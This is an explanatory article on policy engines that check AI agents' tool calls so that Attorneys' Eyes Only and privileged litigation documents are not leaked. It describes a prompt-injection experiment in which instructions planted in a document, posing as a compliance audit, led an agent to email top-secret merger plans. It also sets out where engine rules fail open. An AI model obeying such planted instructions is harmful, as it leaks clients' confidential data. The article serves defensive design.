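# Deny-List Policy Engines for AI Agents Handling Attorneys' Eyes Only and Other Restricted Documents

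## Attorneys' Eyes Only documents and the software that polices AI agents

A deny-list policy engine is software that checks each action an AI agent proposes and refuses any that its rules forbid. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, for example to search a document store, open a file, or draft and send an email. Law firms and other regulated organisations use agents for such tasks on documents that only certain people may see, and the engine is one way to keep those documents from everyone else. A standard example in American litigation is a document stamped "Attorneys' Eyes Only" (AEO), which a company's outside lawyers may read but the company itself may not.

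Suppose a partner at a firm defending a software company asks an agent to summarise the case and email the summary to the company's general counsel. The agent searches the firm's files on the case and draws on a dozen documents. Eleven are harmless, but the twelfth is a licence agreement that the plaintiff, a competitor, handed over with an AEO stamp on every page. The partner may read it, but the general counsel may not, at least not without going through a procedure first. If the summary includes the agreement's royalty rate, the firm has broken a court order, even if the agreement itself wasn't attached.

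The request is ordinary. The D.C. Bar's *Rule 1.4* requires a lawyer to keep the client reasonably informed, and the official comments entitle the client to more or less whatever it wants to know about the matter. Comment 5 makes an exception for court orders that limit some material to counsel. The New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.4. Client Communications* has a similar comment. An agent that tells the client everything is therefore doing what a good associate usually does, but it has to detect when an AEO agreement requires an exception.

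### Protective orders and the counsel-only tier

AEO documents exist because a company cannot withhold a document from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material, just because it is commercially sensitive. Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, printed in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, lets a party obtain anything nonprivileged that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. In patent suits, the Northern District of California's *Patent Local Rules* explicitly bar a party from withholding discovery because it is confidential, unless a court order allows it. The court's own protective order governs discovery unless the judge enters a different one.

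A protective order is a court order limiting who may see and use material exchanged in a lawsuit. Rule 26(c) allows a court to issue one "for good cause". Under item (G) of the rule's listed options, the court can order a party not to reveal trade secrets or other confidential commercial information, or to reveal them only in a specified way, such as under an Attorneys' Eyes Only (AEO) tier.

Not every protective order has an Attorneys' Eyes Only (AEO) tier. The Northern District of California's *Model Stipulated Protective Order*, which the court offers for standard litigation, has a single tier called CONFIDENTIAL. The receiving company's officers, directors and employees may see that material if they need it for the case and have signed an undertaking to obey the order, so a company whose opponent sells the same product could have its confidential material read by a competitor's staff.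 For patent and trade-secret cases, the court offers the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, which has an AEO tier for material whose disclosure to another party would create "a substantial risk of serious harm" that no less restrictive measure could avoid. The protective order in litigation between Wombat and PhishMe in the District of Delaware also had an AEO tier, which barred every employee, officer and director of a party from seeing the material.

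The Ninth Circuit's *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec Corp* (1992) illustrates the fear that secrets disclosed in litigation will leak to a competitor. Two sellers of outlining programs were in a copyright dispute, and Brown Bag's outside lawyers had received the source code of Symantec's program, its development plans and the identities of its beta testers in discovery, all on an attorneys'-eyes-only basis. Those lawyers then withdrew, and a newly hired in-house lawyer took over. Symantec objected to the new lawyer seeing the material, and a magistrate required Brown Bag to hire an independent consultant to read it instead. Brown Bag complained, with some reason, that this crippled its case. The Ninth Circuit applied a balancing test, weighing the risk of inadvertently disclosing secrets to a competitor against the risk that protecting them would stop the other side from proving its claims.

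The concern in these cases is that even an honest in-house lawyer cannot forget what he has read. In the Northern District of California's *Adobe Systems Incorporated v. Davachi et al* (2011), the magistrate judge, borrowing from *Brown Bag*, wrote that a lawyer cannot "lock-up trade secrets in his mind". A lawyer who has read a rival's prices and advises an employer on its own must sooner or later either withhold advice or reveal the secret. Courts therefore ask whether the lawyer takes part in "competitive decision-making", meaning advice on pricing, product design and similar choices that the client makes in light of comparable information about a competitor.

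Whether a lawyer may see Attorneys' Eyes Only documents can depend on facts that a job title doesn't show. Adobe had sued people who sold its products on eBay, and had given a trade association, the SIIA, full authority to manage and settle the suit. Adobe wanted the court to treat the SIIA's litigation counsel as its own house counsel. Although the SIIA did not compete with the defendants, the judge refused access because the SIIA could bring similar cases for its 23 other members, and its lawyer could not forget what he had read when working on them. A policy engine that granted access to anyone listed as the client's lawyer would have wrongly let him see the documents.

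### Who may see an AEO document

Under the Northern District of California's patent template, the party that receives AEO material may disclose it only to these people:

- (a) its outside counsel of record, and those of their employees who reasonably need the material for the case and have signed the undertaking;
- (b) as an option the parties can include, designated house counsel who have no part in competitive decision-making, need the material, have signed, and have cleared an approval procedure;
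- (c) experts who need the material, have signed, and have cleared a similar procedure;
- (d) the court and its personnel;
- (e) court reporters, professional jury or trial consultants, and vendors of litigation support such as copying, translation or data storage, where they need the material and have signed;
- (f) the document's author or a previous recipient, or anyone else who already possessed or knew the information.

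To clear an expert, a party writes to the side that designated the material, enclosing the expert's résumé and naming, among other things, everyone who has paid the expert for professional work in the past five years. If 14 days pass without a written objection, disclosure may go ahead. The expert can thus become a lawful recipient overnight, and the unanswered letter may be the only record of the change. If the other side does object, the two sides have seven days to discuss it, after which the party that wants the disclosure can ask the judge to allow it.

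The order allows disclosure "only to" the people described on its list, unless the court orders otherwise or the designating side gives written permission. The words "only to" exclude everyone else without naming them, including people nobody had in mind when the order was drafted.

An AEO order is what computer security calls an allow-list, which permits what it names and refuses everything else. A deny-list refuses only what it names, so a firm that uses one to enforce the order can fail to block people the order excludes. The rule "Do not email AEO documents to the client" is correct as far as it goes, but it omits the client's parent company, its insurer, its public relations firm and the expert whose 14 days have not run. A better rule blocks disclosure of AEO material to anyone outside the approved group, which puts the court's allow-list inside a deny rule. This works as long as somebody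 keeps the group up to date and the engine detects disclosures.

The template restricts how protected material is used as well as who receives it. The receiving side may use it only to prosecute, defend or try to settle this lawsuit. Suppose the same outside lawyers ask the agent to help them negotiate an unrelated licence, and the agent consults the AEO agreement for a benchmark. The firm has breached the order, even though no new person has seen the document. A rule that checks only addresses will miss this. Rewording the royalty rate does not avoid the breach, because the order also covers summaries and extracts.

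Lawyers have made a mistake much like the case-summary one without any AI involved, as the Northern District of California described in *Apple, Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* (2014). In March 2012 Samsung's outside firm, Quinn Emanuel, wanted to share an expert's report with its client. The report contained the terms of several of Apple's patent licences, including those with Nokia and Ericsson, so a junior associate working late one night redacted it, but missed some of the terms. The firm put the report on a file server and emailed more than 90 Samsung employees instructions for accessing it. Over 200 people eventually received it without authority.

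Samsung and its lawyers argued that the order forbade only "voluntary" disclosure, which they took to mean deliberate disclosure. The judge disagreed, reading "voluntarily" as without a court compelling it, so any unauthorised disclosure broke the order whatever the sender intended. Under an order with similar wording, a firm whose agent leaks AEO material can expect little help from arguing that the leak was unintentional.

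The judge imposed sanctions for a set-up in which one small, predictable error could expose restricted information to hundreds of people, and for the failure to notify Apple afterwards. The judge did not punish the missed redaction itself, which every lawyer in the case agreed was the kind of thing that happens. The sanctions also did not depend on proof of misuse, since the judge was not persuaded that Samsung had used the licence terms in its negotiations. According to the ABA Journal, the sanctions came to $1,145,027.95 for Nokia and $893,825.77 for Apple.

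When the same associate noticed the bad redaction in December 2012, the firm asked one Samsung lawyer to delete one copy and did nothing more. It later pleaded that it had not known the report went out nine months before. A policy engine with a searchable log of everything sent would have shown the earlier transmission. But the engine might well have missed the original upload. The lawyers believed they were sending a redacted report, and an engine looking for an AEO marking on the outgoing file might well have passed the file as redacted.

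### Privileged documents run the other way

Lawyers use the word "confidential" for several kinds of documents, some of which require opposite treatment. A privileged document is a confidential lawyer-client communication that the client may withhold from the other side. According to GPSolo (2023), an American Bar Association magazine, no opposing party or third party may obtain such a communication, apart from exceptions such as the one for crime and fraud. Rule 26 limits discovery to nonprivileged matter, so the client's lawyers withhold the document, say that they are doing so, and describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim.

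The opposing party produced the AEO document and knows what is in it. The receiving lawyers must keep it from their own client.

| Proposed recipient | Opponent's AEO document | Opponent's CONFIDENTIAL document | Client's privileged advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's outside lawyers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Client's executives | No, short of a court order or the opponent's written consent | Yes, if they need it for the case and have signed | Yes |
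| Opponent's outside lawyers | Yes, they already have it | Yes, they already have it | No |

A rule that blocks every confidential document fails for both privileged advice and AEO material. It stops the firm from sending legal advice to its own client, and it stops outside counsel from sending an AEO exhibit to an approved expert or the judge. Narrower rules also fail. Blocking every email to the opponent protects privilege but doesn't keep the AEO licence in the client's summary from reaching the client. Blocking every email to the client protects the licence but leaves the firm unable to email the client at all.

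"Confidential" has a still wider sense under the ABA's Model Rule 1.6(a), which GPSolo contrasts with privilege. The rule bars a lawyer from revealing information relating to the representation without the client's informed consent or some other authority. Practically the whole file is confidential in that sense, so an engine that blocked all confidential material would leave the agent with almost no documents to work on.

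Sometimes an opponent hands over its own privileged document by accident and then notifies the receiving side. Rule 26(b)(5)(B) requires the receiving side to promptly return, sequester or destroy the document, and bars any use or disclosure until the privilege claim is resolved. After that notice, the agent probably should not read the document, let alone send it. To decide correctly, a policy engine therefore needs information on whose document it is, which restriction applies, who is about to receive it and sometimes what has happened since it arrived.

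### Why the check sits outside the model

The model in an AI agent only produces text. To send an email, it writes a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with given arguments, such as an email tool with an address and a message body. Other software reads the request and runs the tool. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* places the controls between the request and its execution. A policy engine is software outside the model that checks each tool call against written rules and permits or refuses it.

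In the case-summary example, the agent requests a series of calls to search the case files, open the twelve documents, write its draft and email the result to the general counsel. The engine can block any of these calls before it runs. For example, it could refuse to open the AEO agreement during a task meant for the client, or refuse to send the final email.

A firm could more simply write "never send AEO material to the client" in the agent's standing instructions, but the model will sometimes break that rule, since nobody can guarantee its output. A more serious problem is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a document or message as an instruction. AWS points out that language models do not reliably separate commands from data because both reach them as the same stream of text. This ought to worry litigators more than most people, because their agents spend much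 of the day reading documents that came from an adversary.

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) compared an agent whose only defence was a prompt telling it not to leak data with one whose actions were checked by an external engine. They gave the agent an email tool and files classified from unclassified to top secret, and asked it to summarise a document and email the summary. In the attack version, the document came from outside and contained planted instructions, presented as a mandatory compliance audit, to send top-secret merger plans to an external address. With only the prompt, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With the engine, it leaked nothing in five trials under each of three policy settings, and it still completed the harmless version of the task every time.

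Five trials with one scripted attack and a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, are weak evidence of how often prompts fail. On AgentDojo, a larger benchmark of such attacks, Palumbo and colleagues found that a prompting defence alone let 14.1% of attacks through, and that adding their engine cut this to 0.9%. Prompting does help, but a failure rate of one in seven is hard to defend to a judge who regards every unauthorised disclosure as a violation. The engine also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

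The experiments support putting the check outside the model, whichever kind of rule it uses, but neither result tests simple deny-lists. In the merger-plan experiment, two of the three settings used rules that listed what the agent was allowed to do, and the third blocked an email only after determining what the agent had already read.

Because the engine is separate from the model, it can also use facts that the model cannot tamper with. In an example from AWS, a shop's engine takes the customer's membership tier from a signed login token, while the order quantity comes from the model's tool call and is not trusted in the same way. The same distinction would probably apply to AEO documents. The model supplies the email address, so the record of who has signed the undertaking should come from a source the model cannot change.

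AWS sells a product of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in recommending one, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the product. The obvious alternative is to have a lawyer approve everything the agent sends. AWS objects that this leads to approval fatigue, a familiar problem with frequent warning boxes, but a human check seems worthwhile for the occasional email that draws on AEO material.

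An external engine is still only as reliable as the facts it receives and the rules it contains. Palumbo and colleagues attach two conditions to their guarantee: the engine must intercept every relevant action before it takes effect, and the facts supplied to it must be accurate. They add that if the written policy permits an unsafe action, the engine will too. Much also depends on the default, which is the engine's decision when no rule matches. AWS's gateway blocks any call that no policy permits. A deny-list allows calls by default, so a tool call that its writers didn't anticipate goes through.

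A system can also settle the question earlier by using capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and grants a specific right to use it. An agent writing to the general counsel would start the job with tokens for the eleven harmless documents but none for the twelfth, the licence agreement, so it could not open that document.

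## How a deny rule is written and evaluated

Suppose an agent has found a licence agreement that the plaintiff stamped AEO, and it calls the email tool to send the file to the client's general counsel. The policy engine must block that email but allow the same file to go to the firm's expert once the expert has been cleared. Whether it does both depends on how the firm words its rules, how the engine combines them, and what the engine does when a fact is missing.

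### One tool call, from request to log entry

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running agents. Its policy engine checks traffic at a gateway between the agent and its tools. The engine came out of preview in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

With each tool call, the gateway receives a signed login token that identifies the user the agent is working for. In the example from AWS's *Policy Overview*, the token belongs to a user named "refund-agent", and the agent calls a refund tool to pay out $450 on order 12345. At the law firm, the token would identify the partner, and the call would specify the email tool, the licence file and the general counsel's address.

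A file name doesn't show whether a document is AEO, and a recipient's address doesn't show whether its owner has signed the undertaking. Cedar, the language AgentCore's customers use to write rules, can't look up either fact. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a repost of an AWS blog post, describes a solution that uses an interceptor, a small program that the gateway runs before the policy engine. In its example, an insurer wants to keep users in the EU from accessing individual claim records. The interceptor looks up the user's location and adds it to the call's arguments, where a rule can test it. A law firm's interceptor would look up the document's label and the recipient's status.

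The gateway then puts all of this into one request, which Cedar's documentation words as the question "Can this principal take this action on this resource in this context?" The principal is the user, the action is the tool, and the context holds the arguments, including whatever the interceptor added. The engine evaluates every rule against this request. Each rule evaluates to true (it applies), false (it doesn't) or an error, and the engine combines these results into a single decision. If the decision is to permit, the gateway runs the tool. Otherwise the tool doesn't run and the agent gets an error message.

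Finally, the engine records its decision. Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, set a refund limit of $1,000 and requested refunds of $500 and $2,000. In LOG_ONLY mode the engine records what it would have decided but blocks nothing, so the $2,000 refund went through. The record for that request gave the mode as LOG_ONLY, the decision as DENY and the reason as "no determining policies", meaning that no rule had permitted the refund. The two refunds looked the same in the ordinary application logs. Kanno found the decisions only in the traces, a separate and more detailed record that has to be switched on.

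AWS recommends starting in LOG_ONLY mode, which is a sensible way to test rules. But a firm that later has to show a judge what its agent sent must check the mode as well as the decision, because an email logged as DENY in LOG_ONLY mode may still have reached the client.

### The parts of a rule

Rule languages differ in syntax, but most rules of this kind have roughly the same parts. In Cedar's terms they are:

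```
effect      permit or forbid
principal   who is asking
action      which tool
resource    what the tool acts on
when        conditions that must hold
unless      conditions that switch the rule off
```

A principal, action or resource left blank matches everything. The rule applies if all three match, every "when" condition is true and every "unless" condition is false.

The principal matters little in a rule that denies AEO exports. Access rules usually determine whether the person asking may open the file, and here the partner may. The breach occurs when the file goes to someone who may not see it. The recipient is an argument of the tool call, so the rule has to rely mainly on conditions that check that argument.

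In AgentCore, the resource doesn't help either. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, it is always the gateway, not a document, and an ordinary rule can read only the tool's input arguments. The document's label therefore has to be passed as an argument too. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* gives an example rule that forbids users to view a model's results when the "sensitivity" argument is "high". This rule can fail if the model supplies that value, because a prompt injection could make it fill in "low". The insurer's interceptor avoids this problem by overwriting any location already in the call.

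AWS also warns against conditions that nobody can test, such as "a reasonable amount" instead of "less than $10,000." Protective orders contain many untestable conditions, such as the requirement that outside counsel's employees reasonably need the AEO material. An engine can't judge whether an employee meets that requirement, but it can check whether a lawyer has put the employee's name on a list of those who do.

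### How Cedar combines the results

Once it has a result for every rule, Cedar reaches its decision in this order:

1. If any forbid rule applies, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if any permit rule applies, permit.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

The last step is the default, so an engine with no rules denies every request. A single matching forbid rule denies a request, regardless of the order in which the firm wrote its rules or how many permit rules match.

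Cedar's documentation includes an example with the same structure as the AEO problem. One rule lets Jane do anything with a particular photo. Another forbids anyone but the owner to view photos tagged "Private". The photo has that tag and belongs to Kevin, so Cedar denies Jane's request to view it, even though the first rule names both her and the photo.

Cedar's designers chose this arrangement partly so that people could understand a forbid without knowing which permits exist or will be added later. This helps a firm under a court order because someone who connects a new research tool and writes a broad permit for it can't accidentally open up the AEO documents, provided that the forbid also covers the new tool. An exception inside a forbid doesn't grant access either. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, an "unless" clause only switches off its own rule, so another rule still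 has to permit the call.

AgentCore's customers now write their rules in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* confirms that every valid Cedar rule still works and that the default is still to refuse. Cedar is also simple enough for software to analyse a rule set automatically, which matters when a firm tests its rules.

### Turning a default-deny engine into a deny-list

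A customer can override Cedar's default denial with a single rule, as in the first design in the AWS post on the HKU site. The insurer's agent has five tools, and the insurer wants to keep policyholders from using the one that summarizes everybody's claims. The first rule permits every user to call every tool on the gateway, and the second forbids policyholders to call the summary tool. The policyholder in the example can still query claims and open claim details, while an adjuster can also get the summary.

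Cedar still denies by default here, but the blanket permit matches every request, so the default never applies and the policy works as a deny-list. A vendor can truthfully describe its engine as default-deny while a customer runs it as default-allow. Finding out how a particular deployment behaves therefore requires checking its rules for a permit that has no restrictions.

The pattern is reasonable because it takes two rules instead of a separate permit for every combination of role and tool. AWS also points out that a new forbid takes effect immediately, which helps in an emergency. AWS recommends forbids for restrictions that nobody should be able to override, but such forbids work equally well with narrow permits.

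The blanket permit also makes the log less useful. For each call it allows, Cedar lists the permits that applied. With narrow permits, the entry for an email to an expert might list the rule on cleared experts. If the blanket permit is the only one, the entry for every allowed call lists the same rule, which allows everything.

Even two rules can be confusing. The AWS post's commentary describes its pair as a ban on the summary tool with an exception for policyholders, but the code and results show that the rules block only policyholders. Since even a published explanation can contain this kind of error, a litigation team probably shouldn't rely on a plain-English description of its rules without testing them on some requests.

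### Engines that permit by default

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a policy engine that keeps a graph of which tools, agents and databases have passed information to one another during a task. Each rule contains a goal (allow, deny or ask the user), a path through the graph, and a condition on the labels or arguments of the items on that path. The engine tries the rules in order, starting with those that have the most specific paths, and acts on the first that matches. If none matches, it allows the call.

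One SEAgent rule denies any flow from a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data to the tool that sends email, through any number of intermediate steps. It therefore catches multi-step leaks, which an ordinary Cedar rule cannot. But the rule has no condition on the recipient, so an AEO version would block email to outside counsel as well as to the client unless the firm added a test on the address, which SEAgent's language allows. SEAgent also labels whole tools and databases, so a firm would probably have to keep its AEO material in a separate database to distinguish the licence agreement from the eleven harmless documents.

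SEAgent used four deny rules and stopped every attack on AgentDojo, where 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. It wrongly blocked only two tasks in a separate set of ordinary ones. The team wrote the rules for the kinds of attack it was testing, so the results are good evidence that a default-allow engine can enforce its list, but they don't show how well it handles attacks the list leaves out.

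If a rule set contains only denials, SEAgent's first-match method and Cedar with a blanket permit give the same answers. Once somebody adds an allow rule, they diverge. In Cedar a forbid always wins, but in a first-match engine a more specific allow rule can win, which would have let Jane see Kevin's photo. When a SEAgent rule requires the user's approval, the user can choose "Always allow this pattern". The engine then writes a new allow rule for that exact path and gives it priority, so a partner in a hurry could create a standing exception to a broader ban.

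Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud systems, falls somewhere in between. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, the engine checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then rules that require approval. If no rule matches, the agent's other settings apply, and the tool runs unless they require approval. A deny rule overrides an allow rule, as in Cedar, but an administrator can install a "hook", a script or model that evaluates each call. If the hook approves a call, that approval overrides even a global denial. Microsoft logs every override, which helps afterwards but doesn't recover a document that has already been disclosed.

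### The AEO rule, worked through

In pseudocode, the main rule for the law firm looks like this, along with the blanket permit that makes the engine a deny-list:

```
permit  anyone, any tool, any document

forbid  anyone, export, any document
  when    document.is_AEO == true
  unless  every recipient is in case.AEO_approved
```

"Export" stands for every tool that could make the document available to someone new. The approved list belongs to the case in which the opponent produced the document, since clearance in one lawsuit is no help in another. Here are four requests to send the plaintiff's licence agreement:

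| Recipient | is_AEO | On the approved list? | Forbid rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside counsel | true | Yes | Switched off by "unless" | Permit |
| In-house counsel, not cleared | true | No | Applies | Refuse |
| Expert, on day 9 of the 14-day objection period | true | Not yet | Applies | Refuse |
| In-house counsel, but the copy has no label | missing | Never checked | Error, so Cedar skips it | Permit |

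The first three answers are right and the last is a breach of the protective order.

This deny rule contains the court's allow-list of recipients, so it also blocks transfers to recipients nobody anticipated. When a labelled AEO document goes through a tool the rule covers, it gets nearly the same protection as it would under a default-deny engine. The rule does not protect documents without a label or cover tools that nobody counted as an export.

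The rule must check that every recipient is approved. A rule that looks for only one approved recipient would allow an email to outside counsel that copies the general counsel, who is not approved.

The rule uses a list instead of a date because a written objection would block disclosure to the expert, and one may be in a lawyer's inbox that the engine has no access to. AgentCore can test the time of a request, but a rule that admits the expert on day 15 could do so despite an objection. Somebody should check for one before adding the expert's name to the list. If they're slow, the firm loses a day or two, which is a much smaller problem than sending the agreement to an expert whom the plaintiff has objected to.

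### A second rule for privileged documents

The client's privileged advice needs its own rule, because the people who may see it are different:

```
forbid  anyone, export, any document
  when    document.is_privileged == true
  unless  every recipient is in case.privilege_group
```

The privilege group contains the client's outside lawyers and the people at the client who need the advice, including the general counsel, who is not on the AEO list.

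Some documents fall under both rules. Suppose outside counsel writes a memo advising the client on settlement and quotes the royalty rate from the licence agreement. The memo is privileged, and because the order covers extracts, it's also AEO. Cedar applies both forbids without needing a special rule for the combination, so the memo can go only to people on both lists. The privilege rule blocks an approved expert, and the AEO rule blocks the general counsel. This leaves outside counsel, who will have to remove the royalty rate before advising the client.

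A first-match engine would also get this right if the two denials were the only rules. But if a lawyer adds a rule allowing privileged advice to go to the client, and the engine checks that rule first, it will let the memo go to the general counsel with the royalty rate in it, without checking the AEO rule.

### When an attribute is missing

The fourth request in the table went wrong because the document had no is_AEO attribute. Perhaps a paralegal saved a second copy of the agreement and the label wasn't copied with it. When Cedar tests is_AEO on that copy, it returns an error and stops evaluating the deny rule before reaching the recipient test. It then decides the request "as if the erroring policy did not exist", according to a comment in its source code. Only the blanket permit is left, so the email goes out.

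The same error in a permit has the opposite effect. If the firm had no blanket permit and relied on a rule permitting export when is_AEO is false, the unlabelled copy would cause an error in that rule. Cedar would skip the rule and, with no other rule applying, refuse the export. A permit that errors therefore fails closed, but a forbid that errors fails open, at least where some other rule permits the call.

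One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) uses two network rules to demonstrate the problem. One let everyone connect to any endpoint, and the other forbade connections to the administrators' endpoint unless an attribute showed that the call came from the administrators' network. For calls from anywhere else, the application left the attribute out instead of setting it to false. The forbid rule therefore caused an error on the very calls it was meant to stop, and Cedar let them through.

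Cedar's designers considered refusing every request when a rule fails. They decided against it because an application that worked with 100 rules could start refusing everything when someone added a faulty 101st. That choice is reasonable for most software but seems less suited to a firm under a protective order, for which a morning of blocked emails is a nuisance but a leak like the one in the Samsung case can lead to sanctions.

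Cedar reports the error alongside its decision, so a firm that builds its own gateway can refuse any request that Cedar permits with errors. It could do this only for export tools and still let searches proceed. The firm can also catch many of the rules that cause these errors before they go live. Cedar's security guide recommends a validator, which compares each rule with a description of the expected data and flags any rule that uses an optional attribute without first checking that it exists. AgentCore requires its customers' rules to pass similar validation.

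Passing the validator doesn't make a rule safe, though. Both of these versions check that the label exists:

```
A.  forbid export
      when    document has is_AEO and document.is_AEO == true
      unless  every recipient is in case.AEO_approved

B.  forbid export
      unless  document has is_AEO and document.is_AEO == false
      unless  every recipient is in case.AEO_approved
```

Versions A and B give the same result for labelled documents. For the unlabelled copy, version A doesn't apply the rule and lets the email go to the general counsel, this time without logging an error. Version B blocks the email because nobody has recorded that the document is safe. The firm should use B and accept that it will block some harmless documents until somebody labels them.

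The example policy in the AWS post on the insurer has the same weakness as version A. Its ban on the claims summary first checks that the user's token lists any groups, then checks whether "policyholders" is one of them, so a policyholder whose token lists no groups would get the summary. The interceptor has a similar gap. If it can't find a user's location, it writes "UNKNOWN", so a rule aimed at users in the "EU" would miss an EU user whose location wasn't found.

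Other products handle missing facts in different ways. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, can also use Cedar. According to Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*, it refuses every tool call if it can't identify the user. Glean, a company that sells workplace search and agents, lets the call proceed instead. According to Glean's *About agent access policies*, a rule has no effect if it contains a typo or an unknown field, or takes too long to evaluate, so that important work doesn't stop. A firm that misspelled the name of its AEO field could therefore get no protection from that rule, which is why Glean's advice to try each rule on a sample call first is important.

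### Rules on inputs and rules on outputs

The rules described so far test a call before the tool runs. Glean's engine can also test the tool's response. A tool-call rule checks the tool's name and arguments, and can block the call or flag it for review. A tool-output rule checks the response before the agent receives it, and can block the whole response, flag it, or filter out only the offending items. If several rules apply, the engine applies the most restrictive outcome.

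Exports need a rule on the input, because an email has already been sent by the time the email tool returns a result. Searches need a rule on the output, because nothing in a query for "royalty terms" shows that the results will include the AEO licence. Glean's documentation includes a similar rule, which removes any document labelled "Confidential" from the search results before the agent receives them.

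If the search filters out restricted documents, the model can't leak them because it never receives them. But the partner is entitled to the licence agreement and will want it for an internal memo, though not for the email to the client. Glean can limit a rule to particular users, agents or tools, but a rule based on the user can't separate these tasks because the same partner does both. The firm could set up a separate agent for writing to clients and filter AEO documents out of everything that agent retrieves. The agent would still treat the filtered results as complete, so its summary might omit an important agreement without warning the partner.

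AgentCore offers similar checks through other parts of the system. An interceptor can remove or redact material in a tool's response. Since June 2026, the policy engine has also been able to use AWS's guardrails to check both inputs and outputs for prompt injection and sensitive data, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). Ordinary Cedar rules can still check only the inputs.

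Neither kind of rule blocks the original case summary. The output rule correctly lets the partner's agent read the licence. When the agent later writes an email that mentions the royalty rate, the input rule checks the address and the text. The text is new, so it has no AEO label, and the email goes out. To stop it, the engine has to keep a record of what the agent read earlier.

Dogwood can do some of this. A rule written in it can depend on earlier calls in the same session, and InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives stopping contact with outsiders after an agent touches confidential data as one of the uses teams want. The firm's rule might be:

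```
forbid  anyone, send email
  when    within the last 24 hours, this session
          opened a document with is_AEO == true
  unless  every recipient is in case.AEO_approved
```

This stops the summary, but it also stops the agent from emailing the client about a hearing date for the rest of the day, because the rule checks only whether the agent has opened the licence, not whether the email uses it.

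According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, each condition is also limited to 24 hours and a single session, and the caller supplies the session's ID. If the agent saves its notes on Monday and turns them into a client email in a new session on Wednesday, the engine has no record that anyone opened the licence. InfoQ reports that rules of this kind also can't use Cedar's automated analysis.

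## What counts as an export, and when the AI provider is a recipient

The agent's email to the general counsel is new text with no AEO stamp, but the protective order still restricts it. Section 3 of the Northern District of California's patent template covers the protected documents, any information copied or extracted from them, all "copies, excerpts, summaries, or compilations" of them, and any conversation or presentation that might reveal them. Other courts' orders have similar wording, such as the stipulated order in *Amneal Pharmaceuticals LLC v. Weiser* (2026), from the federal court in Colorado, which also covers copies, excerpts and summaries.

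A summary of the licence agreement is therefore AEO material, and so is a table of royalty rates that the agent compiles from several agreements. A rule that covers only the original file would miss both. One way to catch them is information-flow control, which applies a document's restrictions to everything computed from it.

The clause doesn't cover information that is already public, that becomes public without a breach of the order, or that the receiving side already knew or later obtained lawfully from someone else. If the plaintiff printed its 4.5% royalty rate in an annual report, the partner can tell the client about it. A filter that searches outgoing emails for "4.5%" would block an email doing so, and would miss a leak that described the rate as "just under a twentieth of sales".

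### Exports by legal effect

A list of export tools is a poor guide to what the order forbids, because the same tool can have quite different legal effects. It's more useful to start from the effects:

| Effect | Example | What the template requires |
|---|---|---|
| A new person sees it | The agent adds the general counsel to a shared folder | The person must be on the order's list of recipients |
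| A new organisation holds it | The agent sends the agreement to a translation service | The vendor must need it for the case and sign the undertaking |
| It enters the public record | The agent files a brief that quotes the royalty rate | The designating side's written permission, or a court order |
| Somebody uses it in another matter | The agent copies a clause into the firm's bank of precedents | No use outside this lawsuit |
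| The firm keeps it after the case | The agent's saved notes still contain the rate | Return or destruction within 60 days |

The AEO rule from the previous section doesn't block public filing, because the court and its personnel are on the approved list. The engine would let the agent file the brief on the public docket, where anyone, including the client, could read it. Under the template, a party that lacks permission to file the material publicly must ask the judge to seal it. If the judge refuses, the party may file it publicly unless the judge instructs otherwise, so whether the engine should allow the filing depends on the judge's ruling.

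It is easy to overlook when a tool sends text to a new organisation. For example, an agent that searches the web for an odd phrase in the licence agreement sends that phrase to the search company, but few people would think to list web search as an export tool.

A subpoena can lead to use in another matter, for example when a litigant in a different case demands the client's licensing files and the agent starts to assemble them. The template requires the client to notify the designating side promptly in writing, to tell whoever issued the subpoena about the protective order, and to cooperate with reasonable steps to protect the material. If the designating side seeks protection in time, the client can't hand over the material without permission until the other court decides.

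Seeing a document can restrict the later work of even a permitted recipient. The template has an optional "prosecution bar", which keeps anyone who receives AEO material from working on patent applications in the same subject area until two years after the case ends. An agent that copies a patent lawyer at the same firm on an AEO summary could trigger the bar for that lawyer. A rule that checks only whether the recipient is allowed to read the summary would not prevent this.

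Retention is hard for any policy engine to control, because keeping a file involves no tool call that the engine could refuse. When the case ends, the receiving side has 60 days to return or destroy all protected material, including abstracts and summaries, and to certify in writing that it has kept none. Lawyers may still keep an archive of pleadings, correspondence and their own work product, even if these contain protected material. This exception probably covers a memo that the agent drafted for the partner, but probably not a search index built from the full text of the plaintiff's documents or a log in which the engine saved every email it checked. The firm has to know where all such indexes and logs are stored, and needs a job that deletes them.

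### Reading can be a disclosure

Most agents use a model that runs on another company's servers. When such an agent summarises the licence agreement, the steps are:

1. The agent calls a tool to open the file.
2. The tool returns the text.
3. The agent's software adds the text to the model's context, meaning the material the model works from, and sends it to the AI provider.
4. The model writes the summary.
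5. The agent calls the email tool, and the export rule checks the call.

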